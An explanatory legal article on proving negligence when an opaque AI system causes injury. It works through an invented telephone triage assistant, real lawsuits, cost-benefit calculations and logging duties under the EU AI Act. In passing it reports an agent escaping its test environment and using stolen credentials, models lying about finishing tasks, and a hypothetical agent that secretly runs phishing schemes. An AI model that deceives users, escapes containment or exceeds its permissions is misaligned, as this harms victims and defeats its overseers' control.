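# Proving negligence when an opaque AI model caused the harm

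## What a negligence claim must prove, and what an opaque model hides

Negligence law lets people recover money from someone whose carelessness injured them. It is part of tort law, which covers private wrongs other than broken contracts, and it applies by default to almost any activity that puts others at risk, from driving to surgery. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, under existing American law, ordinary negligence is the only sort of tort liability that clearly covers the companies that develop AI models. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge, addressed the question in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce saw no conceptual reason why negligence could not cover AI failures, the Law Gazette reported, though English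 courts do not appear to have applied it to one yet.

The defendant is always a person or a company, because an AI system has no legal personality in either country and cannot be sued. California has also barred defendants from pleading that the AI acted on its own. The plaintiff therefore has to find a careless human decision behind what the system did.

### The triage case

In an invented example, the triage case, a clinic answers patients' calls with an automated telephone assistant. One company, the vendor, built the assistant on a general-purpose language model that another company, the developer, had trained. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to serve the public. One evening a patient reports chest pain and breathlessness, and the assistant's advice is to wait until morning. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and survives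 with lasting injury.

The assistant handles 200,000 urgent-symptom messages a year. In the vendor's pre-release test, it gave wrong advice in 4 of every 1,000 cases. If live messages resemble the test, it will give 800 wrong answers a year, or a little over two a day. Many of the people who receive them will come to no harm, because their symptoms pass or because they ignore the advice and go to hospital anyway.

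### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A plaintiff has to establish four elements, which the LSU Law Center's *Negligence* lists as duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards the injured person. Judges decide whether it exists for whole categories of conduct. California starts from a general duty of ordinary care, and the authorities cited in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, allow exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. The clinic plainly owes its patient a duty. The vendor and the developer have never dealt with her, but her physical injury helps her a good deal, because American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan's example of the resulting gap is a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning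 AI sales agent.

An English patient may have an easier route against the clinic. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* reports the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool from an outside developer. The trust could not escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely. It could seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. On the taskforce's analysis, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it took care in deciding to use the AI.

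Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have. Under California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. The care required rises with the danger, and courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. A 0.4 per cent error rate might be excellent in a system that books appointments but much harder to justify in one that handles callers with chest pain.

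To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, not only that the assistant's advice did. The usual test, called but-for causation, is whether the harm would probably have been avoided without the breach. In the triage case, the patient has to show that a careful vendor's assistant would probably have sent her to hospital, and that earlier treatment would probably have spared her the lasting injury. The second point is an ordinary medical question, and she could lose on it even with a perfect case about the AI, since a large clot may do its damage before any doctor can act.

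Some courts relax the but-for test. California juries ask whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. English law has an exception, known as material contribution, for cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not apply this exception to harm that AI causes.

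Damage is the injury and the money that would compensate for it. Hospital records prove most of the damage, and the model's opacity has no bearing on it.

### The standard of proof and the two burdens

Civil courts do not require certainty. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2025), jurors must decide whether each thing a party has to prove is more likely true than not. If they cannot decide, the party has not proved it. A tie normally goes against the plaintiff, who usually carries the burden of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a special education case, describes the party seeking relief as the one who typically bears that burden.

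"Burden of proof" covers two duties, which vLex's *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011) defines using a Missouri decision. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the jury or other fact-finder to consider it. If a plaintiff fails to meet this burden, the judge rules against her as a matter of law before the jury deliberates. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the fact-finder once the evidence is in.

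For someone suing over an AI system, the burden of production is the more immediate danger. If the patient can prove only that she called, what she heard and how badly she was hurt, she has no evidence about what the vendor tested, knew or left out, and a judge may find nothing on breach for a jury to weigh. In American courts she can seek that evidence through discovery, which lets each side demand documents, data and testimony from the other before trial. (English courts call it disclosure.) Once admitted, evidence counts for whichever side it helps, so the vendor's own test report can prove the patient's case.

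Commentators disagree about how serious the obstacle is. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats it as a failure of evidence, because the plaintiff must show what the defendant should have done differently but the defendant holds the information needed to show it. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful. He expects that plaintiffs will usually find enough in discovery to reach a jury when a model's behaviour was egregious. For him, the injustice lies in the expense and uncertainty of getting that far, which lower the settlement a plaintiff can expect and may deter her from suing. He would let a clear malfunction count by itself as evidence of breach, an approach related to the old rule of res ipsa loquitur.

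The early lawsuits give his prediction modest support. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and the parties agreed to settle the following January. In California the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release its model GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. Courts generally assume the allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a suit, so the Florida ruling shows that plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss, but neither case settles whether they can prove what they allege.

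### Why not sue over a defective product instead

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer that sells a defective product is liable for the injury the defect causes, however careful it was. American courts developed the doctrine partly because injured people had the same difficulty proving negligence. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that an injured person can hardly identify the cause of a defect when only the manufacturer knows the manufacturing process.

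The doctrine may help an AI plaintiff less than its name suggests, because she still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Manufacturing defects, where one bottle differs from the others on the line, are the easiest to prove. A flaw in a language model runs through every copy, so Ramakrishnan thinks it is more likely to count as a design defect. A common test for design defects weighs the product's risks against its benefits, much as a court would in a negligence case.

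It is also unclear whether the doctrine applies to software. No American state court has clearly settled whether software in general is a product or a service. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability where AI is part of a physical product such as a robot, but that pure software is unlikely to qualify as "goods". The Law Commission plans to review this. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software. The patient in the triage case was harmed through a telephone call, not by a physical product, so negligence is the claim she can count on being able to bring in both America and England.

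### Secrecy, complexity and variability

People call AI models opaque for three reasons, some of which make it harder to prove breach and others harder to prove causation.

**Secrecy** means that the defendant has the evidence and the plaintiff does not. The patient, for example, has never heard of the vendor's 4-in-1,000 result. Secrecy mostly makes breach harder to prove, because breach depends on what a company knew and what it chose to do. Car and drug manufacturers guard their files just as closely, and courts have long dealt with this by ordering them to hand the files over.

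**Complexity** makes a model opaque even after full disclosure. Programmers wrote the rules of older software by hand, and another programmer could read them. A modern model consists of an enormous number of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically and that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications. The developer can disclose every weight and still be unable to explain a particular answer. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) cites an AI system for triaging pneumonia patients that learned from past records that those with asthma were at low risk. Those patients had done better because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A telephone assistant with a similar flaw would give bad advice to one identifiable group of callers, and inspecting its weights would not reveal the flaw. Complexity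 mainly obstructs proof of causation, because it keeps the plaintiff from tracing a particular wrong answer to a particular choice in training.

**Variability** means that the event may not happen again. Language models usually assign probabilities to possible next words and draw one partly at random, so the same message can produce "go to hospital now" on one call and "wait until morning" on the next. Companies also replace model versions, sometimes within months, so the version that took the call may be gone by the time of trial. This too makes causation hard to prove, because it is hard to tell whether a safer design would have changed this one answer. Variability also makes the vendor's test result harder to interpret. An average of 4 errors in 1,000 is equally consistent with an assistant that fails at random on any message and one that fails on almost every call of one rare type, and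 a careful vendor would want to know which it had.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that variability also undermines proximate cause, the rule that limits negligence liability to foreseeable harm. Because a developer cannot predict which specific error a model will make in response to a new input, the paper concludes that proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply after the fact. This argument is weaker than it seems, because courts have generally required a defendant to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The vendor could not have known that this patient would get this reply, but it knew that some callers with urgent symptoms would get wrong advice, and it had measured how many.

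### Courts judge conduct

A plaintiff does not have to explain the model's computation if she can show what a careful company would have done and that doing it would probably have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan compares AI with two familiar kinds of case. When someone sues a carmaker, courts look at its policies, its deliberate decisions about release and the fatality rate of the model line. When someone sues an employer for negligent supervision, they look at accident rates and the quality of training. Nobody has to work out the neuroscience of the employee who made the mistake. (The comparison has a limit: a lawyer can put a careless nurse under oath and ask what she was thinking, and no comparable witness exists for a language model.)

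How much the opacity matters depends on which decision the patient challenges. She might allege that a careful vendor would have passed every report of chest pain with breathlessness to a nurse, whatever the model answered. A simple rule like that acts on the caller's words, so she can prove it would have caught her call without knowing anything about the model's internals. If she instead alleges that the developer chose poor medical training data, she has to trace causation from the data, through the weights, to the reply she heard, and the model's complexity makes that hard. Ramakrishnan accepts that worries about opacity have more force when it comes to tying the injury to the breach.

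Duffourc and Gerke doubt that the careless decision can always be found. They expect gaps in liability where an AI worked as designed, its manufacturer complied with the safety regulations, and reasoning that nobody can interpret still produced an injurious output. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that current science can neither predict nor prevent some model failures, so a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system with a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 case in which the House of Lords remarked that cricket should not be played at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. He has also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

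Weil's objection carries little weight in the triage case, because the vendor found the failure before release. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the English statement, argues more broadly that in most real examples someone decided to use the AI, and that decision caused the harm. He concedes that a gap remains where the decision was reasonable. If the vendor and the clinic took reasonable care, the patient's negligence claim against them fails, however transparent the model is.

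### Who holds the evidence

Four parties hold the evidence in the triage case. Two kinds of record are especially important. The system log stores an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions and settings. The evaluation record contains the results and internal discussion of tests on a model.

| Holder | Evidence | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her own account, telephone records, hospital records of the clot and its treatment | Damage, and whether earlier treatment would have helped |
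| Clinic | Its contract with the vendor, the settings it chose, its instructions to staff, earlier complaints | Breach by the clinic |
| Vendor | The pre-release test and the discussion of it, the safeguards around the model, the system log of the call | Breach by the vendor, and what the assistant received and answered |
| Developer | Training data, risk logs, the evaluation record, warnings to vendors, the model version itself | Breach by the developer, and how the underlying model behaves on such messages |

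*Operational Agency* (2026) treats a company's training data and risk logs as evidence of what the company could foresee, and the design of its safeguards as evidence of the care it took. This material can also help a defendant if the safeguards were good.

Negligence is harder to prove when several companies are involved. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, and points out how hard it is to prove each one's share in the harm. The vendor may blame the developer's model, the developer may blame the instructions the vendor gave the model, and each can support its story with records that the patient has not seen. Before discovery she has only the first row of the table, and does not know that the vendor ran a test, let alone that it found 4 wrong answers in every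 1,000.

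## Identifying the careless human decision

The patient must file her complaint before she can demand any documents, and the complaint has to accuse a named company of something more specific than running an assistant that gave bad advice. Lawyers usually plead several careless decisions at once and drop the ones that discovery does not support.

### Decisions a plaintiff can attack

| Decision | What the patient might allege | What would prove it |
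|---|---|---|
| Releasing despite test results | The vendor knew that 4 answers in 1,000 were wrong and launched anyway | The test report and the release approval; the manager who signed it |
| Testing too little | The vendor tried few chest-pain messages, or cut the tests short to meet a launch date | The test plan set beside the tests actually run, and changes to the launch schedule; testers who asked for more time |
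| Omitting a known safeguard | The vendor could have bought a filter that catches dangerous advice | Supplier quotations, design proposals, budget emails; the engineer who proposed the filter |
| Not monitoring | Nobody checked a sample of live calls for wrong advice | System logs that nobody reviewed, staffing records; the operations staff |
| Ignoring reports | Nurses at the clinic had already complained of bad advice | Complaint tickets and the replies; the nurse who complained |
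| Failing to warn | The vendor never told the clinic the error rate, or the developer never told the vendor that its model was weak on urgent symptoms | Contracts, product guides, the developer's model documentation; the clinic manager who chose the product |
| Deploying outside the intended use | The clinic put urgent calls through a product sold for booking appointments | The vendor's terms of use and the clinic's settings; the vendor's sales staff |

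The first two accusations work together. If the vendor ran a good test, it knew about the wrong answers. If it didn't run one, the patient can argue that a careful company would have, because negligence law also covers what a defendant should have known. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 drug case in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it. Constructive knowledge means what a careful company would have found out. He still worries that a purely self-interested company may prefer not to test, because a test report shows diligence but also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

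What the patient must prove about causation also depends on which decision she says was careless. If it was the release, causation is easier to show, because the assistant would not have taken the call without it, though the vendor can still argue that whoever answered instead would have given the same advice. If it was thin testing, she has to show that fuller tests would have exposed the fault and that the vendor would then have done something about it. The difficulty of proving causation for an omitted safeguard falls between these two, and she can test the safeguard's effect by experiment, as described in the section on re-running the model.

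A company can be negligent even after a careful release. Each month that the vendor keeps the assistant running is a further decision, made with what it has learned from complaints by then. At two wrong answers a day, a vendor that reads its logs will soon know more about the assistant's errors than it could have learned from its pre-release test.

### Where the standard of care comes from

The jury, or in England the judge, decides what a reasonably careful AI company would have done, since no rulebook defines how much care is enough. The parties argue over the evidence on that question.

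Much of that evidence concerns what other companies do. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecasts that would have kept them in shelter, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. So the triage vendor could be found negligent even if no rival uses a filter, and its position is poor if every rival does.

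Technical standards work in much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case for the defendant, and that breaching one is rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff. Courts asked what the party was using the standard to prove, whether it covered the defendant and the risk at issue, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. The sample is small, as they acknowledge, and includes little on AI. But they plausibly predict that courts will have less reason to defer to AI standards, because standards bodies are writing them before the industry has settled methods or much experience of accidents. A breached standard can still help a plaintiff. An article on developers'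 liability in Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, describes courts as generally treating a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

A company's own safety policy can be stronger evidence against it than any outside document. Suppose a vendor's policy barred the release of any triage product that gave more than 1 wrong answer in 1,000, and the vendor released one that gave 4. The policy shows that the vendor recognised the danger and had thought a lower error rate achievable. It does not set the legal standard, and American courts generally refuse to treat a breach of internal rules as negligence in itself, partly because companies would then write weaker rules. The patient's lawyer would also want to know who approved the exception and what reason that person gave.

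### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can take the standard of care from a statute. Broadly, the plaintiff must show that the defendant violated the statute without a good excuse, that the legislature meant it to prevent this type of accident, and that she belongs to the class of people it protects. The violation must also have caused her injury. California then presumes that the defendant was careless but lets it rebut the presumption, while some states treat the violation only as evidence for the jury to weigh.

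California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act do little for the triage patient. Both apply to developers of the most advanced models, and Ramakrishnan describes them as requiring safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 does not cover the vendor, which trains no frontier model. Nor does it address accidents like one misadvised caller, because it is concerned with catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. California's legislature did find that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risk, but the duties are mostly to publish and report. A developer that files its framework late has broken the law, but the late filing did not cause the patient to be sent home with a blood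 clot.

SB 53 may matter more as a source of evidence than as a basis for negligence per se. It makes large developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks, so a plaintiff can compare a developer's published commitments with its internal records. For negligence per se, the plaintiff would need a law about the conduct itself, such as a rule that telephone triage services must pass every report of chest pain to a nurse. California went further for companion chatbots with SB 243, passed in 2025, which lets people sue over certain injuries without relying on negligence doctrine.

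### The English standard

English law has no doctrine of negligence per se. A claimant (plaintiff) who relies on a breach of statute must bring a separate claim for breach of statutory duty, which can succeed only if Parliament meant the statute to support private lawsuits. Otherwise the breach is at most evidence of carelessness. Britain has no general AI statute, so claimants harmed by AI must rely almost entirely on ordinary negligence.

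The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued its final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement binds no court, but lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect it to be highly influential (*AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). On breach, Burges Salmon reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. A company that trains a general-purpose model is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The triage vendor built a narrow medical product, so it falls in the group likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The model developer's position depends on whether it could foresee that someone would use its model on a clinic's telephone line. The best evidence of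 that would be its own marketing to health companies, if there was any.

The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on how autonomous the AI was and how much supervision someone exercised or should have exercised. An assistant that answers urgent calls with no nurse listening is close to the situation the taskforce had in mind. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that software updates could support an assumed duty of care by an application's developer. A vendor that keeps updating its assistant would then find it harder to argue that its responsibility ended with the sale.

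English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 hospital case: a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's actions. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes from the taskforce's statement that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI. So if the patient accuses a doctor at the clinic of negligence, expert doctors will give evidence on whether competent colleagues would have let the assistant handle such calls. Burges Salmon lists failings that could make a professional liable, including choosing an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence, not checking outputs, and not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

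### Weighing the cost of a precaution

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L).

In the triage case, the vendor could have bought either of two filters that check the assistant's advice before the caller hears it. The figures are based on the assumption that 5 per cent of wrong answers cause an injury and that each injury costs $100,000.

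| | No filter | Filter B | Filter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 messages | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers a year | 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers prevented | | 300 | 700 |
| Injuries prevented | | 15 | 35 |
| Harm prevented (P × L) | | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Yearly cost (B) | | $100,000 | $400,000 |

Omitting either filter looks like a breach. Filter B is the better bargain, at $15 of harm prevented for each dollar against $8.75, but that does not make it enough. Going from Filter B to Filter A costs another $300,000 and prevents another $2 million of harm, so a vendor that had installed only Filter B would still have fallen short. (Whether either filter would have saved this particular patient is a separate question, about causation.)

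At trial, the vendor's expert will dispute the inputs, but disputing the 4-in-1,000 rate is least likely to help. Even if live callers got wrong answers only a quarter as often as the test suggested, and each filter still removed the same share of them, Filter A would prevent $875,000 of harm and Filter B $375,000, both well above cost.

The injury rate is much less certain, because most callers who hear bad advice come to no harm and few report it. If only 0.5 per cent of wrong answers led to an injury, Filter A would prevent $350,000 of harm for $400,000, so leaving it out would be reasonable. Filter B, which would prevent $150,000 of harm for $100,000, would still be required. At 0.2 per cent, the vendor could reasonably omit both. The break-even rates are about 0.57 per cent for Filter A and 0.33 per cent for Filter B, so the experts are arguing over whether the true rate is nearer one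 injury in 20 wrong answers or one in 200.

False alarms could matter even more. A filter that blocks "wait until morning" will sometimes send a healthy person to hospital, and the cost of those visits belongs in B. At $400 a visit, 7,750 needless trips a year would cancel out Filter A's entire advantage. That is under 4 per cent of the assistant's messages, a plausible rate for a cautious filter. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore needs to know the filter's false-alarm rate before trial.

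The plaintiff can also argue for different numbers. An average injury of $100,000 may obscure a few deaths. If one wrong answer in 1,000 kills the caller, and the jury values a life at $10 million, Filter A prevents $7 million of harm a year from deaths alone.

Jurors seldom see this formula. In California, they are asked only what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they may be angry at a company that tells them it put a price on the injuries and chose to save the money. The calculation is most useful to experts and to judges deciding whether a reasonable jury could find a breach. It has to be based on what the vendor knew or should have known when it made the decision, not on what came to light afterwards.

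### What courts have accepted so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how little a plaintiff needs at the start of a suit. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character Technologies' chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims proceed, as reported in MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. On duty, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as writing that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public. She pointed to the many allegations that they knew of the risks. The negligence allegation she let proceed is therefore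 close to the first row of the table of decisions, release with knowledge of a danger.

Nobody had to prove this, because the parties agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement also covered related suits in other states. When the ruling came out, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases end. The settlement doesn't show whether that hope was false. It suggests that the defendants preferred paying to going to trial, possibly for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

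*Raine v. OpenAI*, the California suit over the death of Adam Raine, mostly alleges that OpenAI tested too little. According to the complaint, safety evaluation was compressed into a week, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Seven more suits followed on a single day in November 2025, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and many make similar allegations. A complaint filed that December, over a man who killed his mother, also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board, knowing that testing had been cut short. In its defence OpenAI also points to tests on users' mental health, which it says GPT-4o passed.

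The plaintiffs allege a changed launch date, objections from named staff and a board approval, and evidence of these should exist if they are right. It will be harder to show what the missing weeks of testing would have found. The coordinated California cases were still ongoing on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families in a San Francisco courtroom learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

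*Walters v. OpenAI* went further than either case, and the plaintiff lost. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was untrue and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the plaintiff's evidence could not support a verdict. One of the court's several reasons was that Walters had not shown negligence. He had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and of its warnings to users. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was itself careless, but the court answered that such a rule would amount to liability without fault.

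A defamation ruling by one state trial court does not control an injury case, and Walters had suffered no real loss. But the triage patient could easily leave the same gap in her proof. The 4-in-1,000 result alone shows only that the system makes mistakes. She also needs an expert to testify that a careful vendor would have done something about those mistakes, and to explain what.

### When no known precaution would have worked

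For some failures, victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer neglected. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user, who has no way to detect it. To recover from the developer, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no known precaution that would have done so.

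Weil points out that when the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he should have bought a smaller car. The first questions concern what economists call care levels, and the others concern activity levels, which negligence law mostly ignores. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built or released such a system given the state of the science. He therefore claims that negligence "has no purchase" on failures that science cannot yet prevent, and he proposes strict liability instead. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay when its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified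 the model intended or could have foreseen it.

Ramakrishnan disputes both steps. Releasing a model with a large remaining risk can be described as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. Even if it is an activity-level choice, courts have held such choices negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the court treated a drug company's duty as ranging from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market. He adds that society accepts driving, so courts do not question a driver's decision to make a trip, but society has not accepted the release of dangerous systems on the ground that nobody knows how to make them safe. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had released a model despite being unable to reduce the risk would be inviting punitive damages.

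His argument is the stronger one where somebody had measured the risk. It is weaker on *Bolton v. Stone*, the English cricket case he relies on. The woman hit by the ball lost because balls had so rarely been hit out of the ground that the risk was not substantial. *Walters* also counts somewhat against him, since the court refused to let a jury consider a theory close to his. He also accepts that American judges sometimes dismiss challenges to the mere sale of a product, out of deference to legislatures or ordinary social practice.

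Weil's argument still applies where the developer had no reason to expect that kind of behaviour, because negligence requires foreseeable harm. Such cases may be getting rarer. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which companies said they had seen models circumvent constraints and lie to users about finishing tasks. A developer that had such reports would struggle to call an agent's deception unforeseeable, even if nobody predicted the phishing emails.

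Without the filters, the triage case would depend on this dispute. Suppose the clinic's only alternative was to have nurses take every message, and that they gave 1 wrong answer in 1,000. Keeping the assistant off the line would then prevent 600 wrong answers a year, or $3 million of harm on the original estimates. If nurses cost $12 more per message than the assistant, they would add $2.4 million a year, which is less than the harm prevented, so putting the assistant on the line would itself be careless. If they cost $25 more, they would add $5 million, and a court applying Hand's test would find the release reasonable.

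## Keeping the records: logging duties, preservation and lost evidence

Unless somebody stored a record of the few-minute call in the triage case, the patient's memory is the only account of it. Emails and test reports tend to survive because employees keep them for their own use. System logs are less likely to survive because they grow with every message, hold private medical details, and often sit on servers that delete old entries automatically.

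### What has to survive

An expert examining a failure later has to reconstruct everything that went into the answer. That includes the caller's words, the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape every reply), the model version and its settings, and often documents that the vendor's software looked up during the call.

| Item | In the triage case | What nobody can prove without it |
|---|---|---|
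| Input | What the patient said | That she mentioned breathlessness as well as chest pain |
| Output | The advice she heard | That the assistant told her to wait, if the vendor disputes it |
| Model version | The exact release that took the call | That a later re-run uses the same model |
| System prompt | The vendor's instructions, and any the clinic added | Whether an instruction to avoid needless referrals produced the advice |
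| Retrieved documents | The triage guidelines the software looked up | Whether an outdated guideline misled the model, and who supplied it |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the vendor allowed | How often the same message would have drawn the same wrong answer |
| Tool calls | Any attempt to transfer the call | Whether the assistant tried to reach a nurse and the telephone system dropped the transfer |
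| Safety-filter scores | The danger score a filter gave the reply, and the threshold for blocking it | Whether a filter was running at all, and whether it missed the danger or someone had set the threshold too high |
| Human overrides | A nurse's decision to act on an alert or dismiss it | Whether a person had the chance to stop the advice |
| Timestamps | When each step happened | How many hours of treatment the delay cost, and which settings were live |

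If only the input and output were kept, the patient can still show that the advice was wrong, but she may be unable to show whose mistake it was without the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the model version.

The logged input for a telephone assistant should include the audio, because speech-recognition software turns the caller's words into text before the language model receives them. If the software transcribes "chest pain" as "just pain", a text-only log will show a sensible reply to a mild complaint, and the patient will seem to have misdescribed her symptoms.

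A version number is useful only while the model still exists. The vendor usually can't keep a retired version available, because the developer holds the weights and the vendor only has access over the internet. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A vendor whose developer has made no such commitment could ask for one in the contract.

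Logging tool calls matters more for systems that act as well as talk. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a cybersecurity agent that escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into an unaffiliated company. The record of that episode contains roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, nearly all of which would be missing from a log of only the agent's opening instruction and final answer.

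Companies often keep poor records of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises firms for offering an organisational chart as evidence. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with authority to intervene, the event that triggers intervention, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. If the clinic claims that a nurse supervised the assistant, the patient's lawyer will want her name and the alerts she saw that evening.

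The cost of storage is a weak reason for a vendor not to keep records. If each message took 50 kilobytes of text, a year's 200,000 messages would fill 10 gigabytes, far less than an ordinary laptop holds. Audio would take more space, but still not much for a business. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping everything.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd: the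 start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a triage assistant, it does not mention the model version, system prompt or sampling settings, so a vendor could argue that it complied without storing any of them.

Two further articles require companies to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, applies to the provider, which is the vendor in the triage case. Article 26(6) applies to the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, so the clinic would have its own duty. Each duty covers only logs under that company's control, and data protection law can change the period.

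An English claimant generally has three years to sue over a personal injury, and a Californian suing the vendor generally has two. A vendor that deleted its record of every call after exactly six months might satisfy the AI Act, provided that period suited the system's purpose, but it would destroy the evidence long before the deadline for a claim. By contrast, Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years.

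None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of such products. The regulation did not change the content of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

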